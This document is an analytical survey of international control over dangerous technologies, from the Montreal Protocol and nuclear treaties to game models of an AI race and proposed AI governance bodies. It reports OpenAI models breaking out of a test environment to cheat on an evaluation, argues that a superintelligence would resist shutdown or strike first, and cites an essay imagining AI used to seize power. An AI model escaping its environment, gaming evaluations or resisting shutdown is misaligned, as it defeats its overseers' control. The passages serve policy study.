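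The first serious test came in 1995, when Russia announced that it could not stop production on time. The other members restricted its exports despite its objections, and foreign donors then helped pay to close its factories. A second test came in 2018, when scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government investigated factories, and emissions fell. The scientists had not needed permission to collect this evidence, whereas arms inspectors usually need it.

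### The Security Council and its five exceptions

On paper, the United Nations Security Council has the widest powers of any international body. It can authorise war or order every country to impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the permanent five vetoes the decision.

The UN Security Council used these powers most fully against Iraq. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Council ordered it to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and to put all material usable in nuclear weapons under the IAEA's "exclusive control". Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, but they supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. This is the clearest case of an international body taking control of a state's most dangerous assets, but it required a military defeat, and the armies that defeated Iraq belonged to member states, not to the Council.

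The Council cannot do this to a permanent member. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eleven members voted to condemn the invasion, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. The Council lifted its sanctions, but they would return 30 days after a complaint from any party to the agreement unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China, which had been unable to block the decision, declared the procedure invalid, and the arrangement could not make them enforce the sanctions.

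### Nuclear arms control after New START

None of these bodies has ever had authority over the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which are by far the largest. The two governments limited them through treaties with each other. The last one, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's bases a year.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after the United States backed Ukraine in the war, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. Within a week, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia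 would not exceed the limits as long as the United States did not.

Such informal restraint can last for a while. Both sides kept to an earlier agreement on missile numbers for years after it expired in 1977. But the new promise came without inspections, so each government had to rely on its satellites and spies. Governments can count missile silos fairly well from satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads each missile carries.

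### How far up the scale?

The table places each arrangement on the six-level scale from the opening section.

| Arrangement | Level reached | Main exemption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rhine Commission and Telegraph Union | 2. Common rules, with appeals on the Rhine | For telegrams, anything a government considered dangerous to the state |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2. Common rules | Nobody can inspect without consent or the Security Council's support |
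| New START, 2011–26 | 3. Inspection, but by the rival and not a common body | Shorter-range and stored warheads |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3. Outside inspection | The five recognised nuclear states and countries that never joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3, with some majority decisions | Sites the American president decides to protect |
| Euratom | 4 for civilian nuclear supply, and 5 in name only | Material for defence |
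| *Montreal Protocol* | 4. Binding majority decisions | Chemicals not yet on the list |
| Security Council | 4, and 5 in Iraq after 1991 | The five permanent members |

Great powers have accepted binding majority decisions on refrigerants and, in France's case, on civilian uranium. They have also accepted inspection of some weapons, but they have not let a common body decide whether they may keep their nuclear weapons.

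The destruction of the American and Russian chemical arsenals comes closest to an exception, since both countries let international inspectors watch. But by the 1990s chemical weapons no longer decided wars between great powers, because soldiers had masks and protective suits and both governments had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

South Africa and Ukraine, neither of them a great power, also gave up nuclear weapons, but they did not hand them to a common authority. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996.

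### Why do great powers put their own survival first?

Nathan Sears tried to explain this record in his 2022 dissertation through securitisation, which means persuading people that something threatens their survival so that they accept exceptional measures. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that draws on Sears, gives an example. If air pollution from a power station near the border kills ten people a year in the next country, nobody expects that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile kills five, bombing the launch site seems a real possibility.

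Macrosecuritization is securitization meant to protect something larger than a state, such as humanity. By Sears's definition, it fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states do too little "to reduce or neutralize the danger".

Sears examined ten cases. The essay lists four as successes or partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, which is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The other six were failures: international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", loss of biodiversity and artificial intelligence.

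What separated them, he argued, was whether the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger and that this should come before their other concerns. In each failure, a story about national survival defeated one about human survival. Governments then feared each other more than the technology. According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, three conditions influence which story wins:

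- how stable the balance of power is;

- how much influence those warning of each danger have at home;

- what leaders themselves believe about the threats.

He studied three cases in detail, including the atomic negotiations of 1942–46 and the Biological Weapons Convention.

Sears's coding is open to question. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his work, Belfield (2023) doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme ever. By Sears's own definition the convention looks like a failure, because governments agreed but the danger grew. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter than Sears about nuclear weapons and consider every attempt so far a failure.

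Belfield also suggests counting the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against each other's missiles, because such defences might have encouraged a first strike. This supports Sears's claim that rivals can agree on a common danger. But the United States withdrew in 2002, and no authority could have stopped it.

Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union and the United States were enemies when they agreed to limit missile defences and ban biological weapons, and climate policy made little progress in the 1990s, when great-power rivalry was unusually weak. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear weapons have become part of the identity of the states that own them, so disarmament threatens more than their defences. That may be true, but this attachment is hard to distinguish from a belief that the weapons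 keep them safe.

### Did the successes have easier problems?

Another possibility is that the great powers agreed where they had little to give up. The table sets Sears's results beside three features that might have made a problem easier. The judgements in the last three columns are rough and are not his. The table combines the two climate cases and leaves out artificial intelligence, where governments are still deciding what to do.

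| Case | Sears's result | Did great powers have to give up much military strength? | Was there a cheap substitute? | Was compliance easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Success | No | Yes, for most uses | Yes, from air samples |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Little | Yes, nuclear weapons | No |
| Nuclear proliferation | Partial success | No, they kept their own weapons | For some states, an ally's protection | Fairly |
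| Nuclear winter | Partial success | Yes | No | Partly |
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Yes | No | Not by inspection alone |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Yes | No | Partly |
| Climate change | Failure | Little | Not at first | Fairly |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Little | Seldom | Partly |

Ease of verification does not explain which agreements governments have reached. They banned biological weapons with no way to check compliance, and have failed to stop global warming although they can estimate each other's use of coal and oil quite well. Verification matters more once an agreement is in force. Air samples exposed illegal production of CFCs in China within a few years, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until defectors described it.

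Low military value helps international bodies gain authority over a technology, but the climate and biodiversity cases show that it is not enough. In the three clearest successes, there was also an acceptable substitute. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. In the arms-race game, a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both states hold back. A substitute that is nearly as good can remove that gain, so the state needs little or no threat of punishment to hold back. The *Montreal Protocol* also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave them a reason to join.

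Nuclear winter does not fit the pattern, because a government that wanted to rule it out would have had to give up most of its warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev said the idea of nuclear winter influenced him, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, and the remaining weapons could probably still cause a nuclear winter. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only eight cases, and their features were judged after the results were known.

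Timing may matter as well. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to examine why nuclear weapons still exist. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that when the bomb was new and would have been easiest to control, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time more of them recognised the danger, states had organised their defences around it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make great wars rarer, though they would make any that did occur far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones, so each has a reason to put off disarming.

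The ozone layer was an easier case because the evidence arrived before any government depended on the chemicals for its safety. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Chesterman (2026) mentions this as a case of swift action in *Architecture Without an Architect*, but thinks that major changes in international institutions normally require a crisis. His examples include the League of Nations after the First World War and the IAEA after Hiroshima. But a crisis can take decades to have its full effect. Germany launched the first large gas attack of the First World War at Ypres in 1915, and governments did not sign a treaty abolishing chemical weapons and providing for inspectors until 1993.

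## Does advanced AI strengthen the case for a common authority?

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Superintelligence might give its owner a lead that keeps growing, which would make great powers compete for it even harder than they did for the atomic bomb. It might also escape its owner's control, which gives each power a reason for restraint that the atomic bomb did not. Together, these possibilities strengthen the case for some common authority over AI, but they also make a very powerful authority more dangerous.

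### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing for superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may provoke a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

The simplest risk is being overtaken. At most one country can come first, and it may not be the United States, where people talk most about a race.

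AI makes war more likely partly because its capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but they may disagree about whose AI is better, so both may expect to win a war. One side may not know that the other has already broken into its military computers. Competition over AI also aggravates the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that even current systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis.

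People might lose control of AI because of how developers train it. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but they largely do not know why it behaves as it does, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. A far more capable system that did the same might be impossible to stop.

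Racing to build advanced AI leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. It also leaves the decision to release a system to whoever is least careful. Suppose five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If any of them can release it, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent. A voluntary league would not help much if the least careful project stayed outside it.

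But the danger of losing control also gives rivals a common interest in sharing what they learn about safety, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety knowledge in the same way, which requires no common authority. They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

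### Could AI defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy the cities of a strong one. If superintelligence took that power away, the country that built it could make all the others submit.

James Fearon thinks this unlikely. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) points out that North Korea has only 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

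A surprise attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If it took 1,000 steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. The defender could also make an attack harder by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI could track submarines at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its enemy's country in advance.

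Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AI might make a country much richer and stronger without helping it prevail in a nuclear crisis. If he is right, winning the AI race is worth less than many people assume, and the winner still could not establish a common authority by conquest, one of the routes Hobbes described.

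Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, but he considers this fanciful and sees little use in planning against unlimited powers. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people guessing at a superintelligence's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is strong when applied to AI whose abilities we can describe, but weaker for AI that devises methods no human has thought of.

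Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, observes that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could prompt a preventive attack even if no such strike were possible. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that an AI race makes little sense because the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and states will take great risks to restore deterrence if it fails.

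Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, because AI could help them make biological weapons. The great powers would share an interest in preventing this, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But the same biological research can produce medicines, so inspectors would find it hard to tell what to forbid.

### Faster change and hidden cheating

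MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They imagine recent history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one his brother's government reached.

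A small lead could also become a very large one. In one of their examples, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), so its growth rate keeps rising. If one country is one unit of time ahead of another on this path, its economy is about 20 times as large when the trailing country is at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large when it is at *t* = 2. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio between them would never change.

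This makes the commitment problem worse, because a state that expects to fall so far behind has little time to test the leader's promises.

Speed is an even bigger problem for Kant's proposal, because he expected republics to spread gradually from one powerful state and governments to learn from the harm their wars caused. If research moved ten times faster, the progress made in the 21 years between the world wars would take about two. Voters and diplomats would not think ten times faster as a result, although AI advisers might help them.

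Kant also relied on citizens refusing to fight unnecessary wars. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would need far fewer human supporters. Citizens might still pay for a war and die in it, but they could no longer stop it by refusing to serve. A country could therefore keep its elections but lose some of the restraint that Kant expected to make republics peaceful.

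Cheating is harder to detect with AI than with atomic bombs. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's economic and military secrets. In 1946 the American consultants could build their plan around uranium because every bomb programme needed it. Large stocks of advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

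AI gives states more reason to want a common authority but makes an effective one harder to design, because an authority that misses most violations needs very large fines to deter cheating. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Such a cartel would be closer to a league of the strong than to a world government.

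### When would self-interest favour a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when states would stop racing without anyone forcing them to. They model the race as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state can either race or pause to make its AI safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it pauses, a rival that keeps racing becomes more likely to win.

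A state gets 1 for winning safely. If its rival wins safely it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whichever of them caused it. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

*C* > *Wqb*/*r* − 1.

Here *r* is the risk from racing, *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *b* is the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses, from 0 (none) to 1 (certain victory). The boost is smaller when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, because a little extra speed is then less likely to decide the race.

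Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the boost is 0.78. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.78/0.15 − 1 = 1.6, so a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is already racing, the threshold rises to 8.9, because a state that pauses will probably lose and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. The table gives further results from the published formulas.

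| Situation | Both will pause if each expects the other to | Both will pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| The same, but with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, and the frontrunner has a 90% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

For evenly matched states, a *C* between the values in the two columns creates an assurance problem, since mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. If *C* is below the value in the first column, both race. In the last row, when *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

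Inspectors could be very useful when the two states have a moderate fear of catastrophe, because each mainly needs to know that the other has paused. If their fear is weaker, only penalties would stop the race, but such governments are unlikely to create a body that can impose them. If their fear is very strong, they would pause without such a body. Fear strong enough to produce a powerful authority might therefore make that authority unnecessary, at least for the governments that felt the fear.

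The model makes pausing look easier than it probably is. It assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one of the states still builds superintelligence and enjoys the benefits. This describes careful development better than a ban, which would deny both states those benefits and appeal less to one that expected to win. The game also ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser might still build a dangerous system of its own. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would leave less room for a pause, and they note that elections may push leaders towards short-term decisions.

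The model also assumes that both governments accept the same estimates of risk and cost. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers. Gunitsky points out that such numbers reflect personal confidence, since there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. A government that put the risk at 5 per cent would have a threshold of 2.9 in the first row instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite expert warnings, the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But leaders make the decision, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

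### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain the AI race without a common authority, called mutual assured AI malfunction. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, the idea is that a state making an aggressive bid for superintelligence invites its rivals to sabotage it through espionage, cyberattacks or possibly strikes on data centres. Because the state expects this, it doesn't make the bid. As in Waltz's account of nuclear deterrence, rivals restrain each other through fear.

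But sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, because it mostly just denies a state what it was trying to gain. If a superintelligence project costs 20 and would be worth 100, it remains worth attempting unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 per cent.

Critics doubt that the chance would be so high. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and can hardly imagine either superpower going to war with the other over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then the attacker might have very little time. Mueller adds that a state can hide its facilities or harden them against attack.

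The threat may still buy time, since even a partly successful attack could delay a project. But it makes each government's safety depend on correctly guessing how far its rival has got. If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, the attacker would also be risking war to prevent something less dangerous than it feared.

### A danger that nobody can deter

All these threats target governments. Gunitsky argues that deterrence theory is much less useful against a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Nuclear deterrence works because each state has cities and people that its enemy can destroy, and an AI system has neither. People could threaten to switch the system off, but the threat works only if the system expects people to carry it out and values its own survival. The system might also have copies running elsewhere.

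Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence would resist being switched off, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. If so, a threat to switch it off would matter to it, but it might respond by acting first. They also describe a possible security dilemma between people and an AI that is not yet superintelligent, in which each side fears what the other will do later and so may want to strike first.

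Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their armies is a better comparison. An army strong enough to defend a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which makes the army worse at fighting. Restrictions on AI also limit what it can do for its owner.

Rivalry makes even a rogue system more dangerous because a state that restrains its AI may fall behind one that does not, so each is tempted to loosen the restraints. A common authority could help by imposing the same restraints on everyone. It would need to act early, because the threat of punishment might deter a government from building a dangerous system but would not stop a system already out of control. Inspecting and stopping projects would therefore matter more than punishing them afterwards. Those powers lie around the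 third to fifth levels of the scale in the opening section, well short of a monopoly of force, although a great power that refused to stop would still be a problem.

### Two paths to a world government

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways in which explosive growth could lead to global government. A single country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and govern it in practice. Or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage the new technologies and avoid a race.

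A decisive lead in AI corresponds to Hobbes's route by conquest, though the leading country might not have to attack anyone. It could come to dominate other countries by building industry in space or on the high seas before anyone else was able to. Hobbes would have accepted their submission as binding, but Kant would not have.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States seek a healthy lead in AI, use part of that lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States had finished, or refuse to give in afterwards. The plan has the same weakness as Bertrand Russell's hopes for the American atomic monopoly, since it works peacefully only if the rival yields.

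An American monopoly could also threaten Americans. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines the head of a government AI programme using superintelligence to seize power. If the president sent the army to take the data centres, the AI could defeat it. The essay concludes that the likely result is a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a tyranny builds the system first. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the AI obeys one person, that no comparable system opposes it and that other countries' nuclear weapons do not matter. Even if the essay is only partly right, it matters who controls the AI within the winning country as well as which country wins.

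Agreement would be safer, and AI might make it easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two nations could build a treaty's limits into their automated armies, in a way each could verify, or rely on AI "treaty bots" to enforce it. Either arrangement would ease Fearon's commitment problem without a sovereign. But each side would have to be sure that the other was running the software it claimed to run and had no secret forces, so cheating would still be hard to detect.

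States may also have to agree early. Two evenly matched states, each with a 50% chance of winning everything, might both prefer a guaranteed half. Once one state is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power may be feasible only if governments work on them before an intelligence explosion.

On either path, they warn, the constitution of a global government could last an extremely long time, because it would face no competition from other states and AI could help preserve it. Caplan thought totalitarian regimes ended largely because new leaders lost faith in them. A regime run by AI could avoid this by repeatedly replacing its workforce with fresh copies of a perfectly loyal system. A constitution with a 1 per cent chance of fundamental reform each year lasts a century on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01 per cent, the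 average would rise to 10,000 years.

Mistakes in a well-meant constitution would last just as long. Its founders could give it an expiry date, as six governments did with the European Coal and Steel Community treaty of 1951, but someone outside the authority would need enough power to enforce that date.

Republican restraint faces the same difficulty. Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote in a 2024 article on superintelligence and republican constitutionalism, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that such an AI "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Republics limit their rulers by leaving other people strong enough to resist, and nobody could resist a body with such powers. Applied to superintelligence, Deudney's principle of mutual checks would therefore mean dividing control before anyone built it, so that no government, company or official could direct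 it alone. The people doing the checking would also need independent advice, because requiring three offices to approve a decision adds little protection if they all consult copies of the same AI.

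## What common authority over AI has been proposed, and what have governments accepted?

Researchers have proposed several international bodies to govern advanced AI. The most ambitious plan would let the United States and China together halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Governments have accepted much less. By early December 2026 they had created a United Nations panel of scientists and a forum for discussion, and the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these can send inspectors to a data centre or overrule a great power.

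### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty's members would stop all work towards superintelligence until someone could build it safely, which might take decades.

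An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. A technical body would handle the details. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten some rules for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

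Nobody can reliably predict an AI model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |

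The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model that was near the frontier in 2025.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a secret cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴.

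Better training methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and 16 chips could then do in a week what takes them two years now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers may be feasible, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on data centres, because a few people could develop a new method without a large building.

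If a state broke the rules, the Council could call for sanctions or require the state to give up its chips. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against it, or even against a country that had never joined. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

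For most countries, this would amount to a Hobbesian sovereign shared by two governments. These countries would have to obey rules they had no vote on, and could face force if they refused. This is level four on the six-level scale, close to level five, because nobody could use a large cluster without supervision, although the owners would keep their chips. Kant would have objected to using force against countries that had not consented.

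The United States and China would accept much less authority over themselves. The whole Council would have to consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site, so each country could block inspections on its own territory. The Council also could not find either country in breach without that country's vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, since an accused government cannot veto an inspection.

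The two powers would therefore have to restrain each other. Each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites, use its own spies and satellites, and be able to attack as a last resort. This is republican restraint at the third level, backed by something like mutual sabotage. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's large chip clusters. That would allow punishment without an air strike, but either government could misuse the switch in an unrelated quarrel.

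A larger Council would be fairer but would agree less often. If each member had a 10 per cent chance of vetoing a decision, two members would approve it 81 per cent of the time, and five members 59 per cent.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. Part of the draft is also out of date. The agreement was meant to take effect before AI could do much AI research, because after that inspectors would have to check how people were using existing models as well as whether they were training new ones. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, so an agreement signed now would probably need the more intrusive checks from the start.

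### Inspectors, a joint laboratory or a cartel

Other proposals would require less of the great powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate with an agreement among the states that control the supply of advanced chips. These states could refuse to sell the newest chips to a country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". The agency would reach the third level. The plan resembles Kant's league in that members would exclude a violator instead of attacking it. The threat of exclusion would work well against a country that imports its chips, but hardly at all against the United States, and less against China as its own chip industry improves.

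Belfield also considers a joint laboratory, led by the United States with its allies and leading Western companies. The think tank Forethought compares similar ideas in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks). It tentatively prefers an international project to leaving the work to regulated private companies. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but would be harder to set up and could get stuck in the Security Council.

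Middle powers could also build a shared AI laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It argues that middle powers could build leading models together, and need to do so to protect their sovereignty.

A joint laboratory would own its computers and models, which puts it at the fifth level within the project, but it would have no authority over anyone outside. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a monopoly. Without one, a joint laboratory would compete with other developers. A Western laboratory that won the race could become a Hobbesian conqueror. A laboratory shared by the United States and China would be closer to republican restraint if neither country could direct it alone.

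Vaynman and Volpe's cartel for making military AI recognisable would have common rules and perhaps some inspection, so it belongs at the second or third level. Its members would join out of self-interest, as in Kant's account of commerce, but most of the world would have no say. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own companies, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to outsiders. Sharing the benefits would give poorer countries a reason to accept rules made by richer ones.

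### China's proposals for global governance

China's government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025 and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets out a fuller design. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project.

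One proposal is for a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would set standards, review whether countries kept their commitments, settle disputes and help poorer countries develop AI. In an emergency, governments would coordinate to suspend risky experiments, stop the use of a model or freeze funds. A country that broke its commitments would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, although treaties might later add firmer obligations.

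This design is Kantian because it relies on consent and on the hope that trade and shared technology will bring countries together. But it leaves out Kant's first condition, constitutional government at home, which China's government would not accept. It starts at the second level and could reach the third if reviewers were allowed to inspect laboratories. Damage to its reputation is a weak penalty for a great power that expects to gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

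The proposal also serves China's interests, because a rival controls the best chips and China would gain from equal access to them. The World Internet Conference report criticises export controls and exclusive "small cliques", a term that fairly describes most of the American proposals. But many poorer countries have the same complaint, so the argument is more than a Chinese bargaining position.

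| Proposal | Who joins | What the body may inspect or own | Who decides | What violators face | Level and closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement | The United States and China, then others | Inspects large chip clusters, training and research | The two founders, each with a veto | Sanctions, sabotage or air strikes | 4 to 5 for most countries (Hobbes), 3 for the founders (republican restraint) |
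| Agency with chip controls | Most states | Inspects AI development | Member governments, and chip suppliers for sanctions | Loss of advanced chips | 3 (Kant) |
| Joint laboratory | Allies or middle powers | Owns its own computers and models | The partners | Nothing, if they are outside it | 5 inside the project only (depends on who shares control) |
| AI cartel | Leading states and companies | May check that military AI is recognisable | Its members | Exclusion | 2 to 3 (a Kantian league, but only of the strong) |
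| UN platform | All UN members | Reviews compliance | Governments, under a General Assembly mandate | Loss of reputation | 2, perhaps 3 (Kant) |

### What governments have accepted

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They grew out of a 2024 summit. According to Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, governments there did not want anything more ambitious and had no money for it. The panel, which first met in July 2026, advises governments, and the dialogue gives them a place to talk, so both are at the first level.

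The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act of 2024 is binding law, passed under a procedure that allows a large enough majority to overrule a member government, which puts it at the fourth level. But the act does not cover military AI, and none of the three great powers belongs to the EU.

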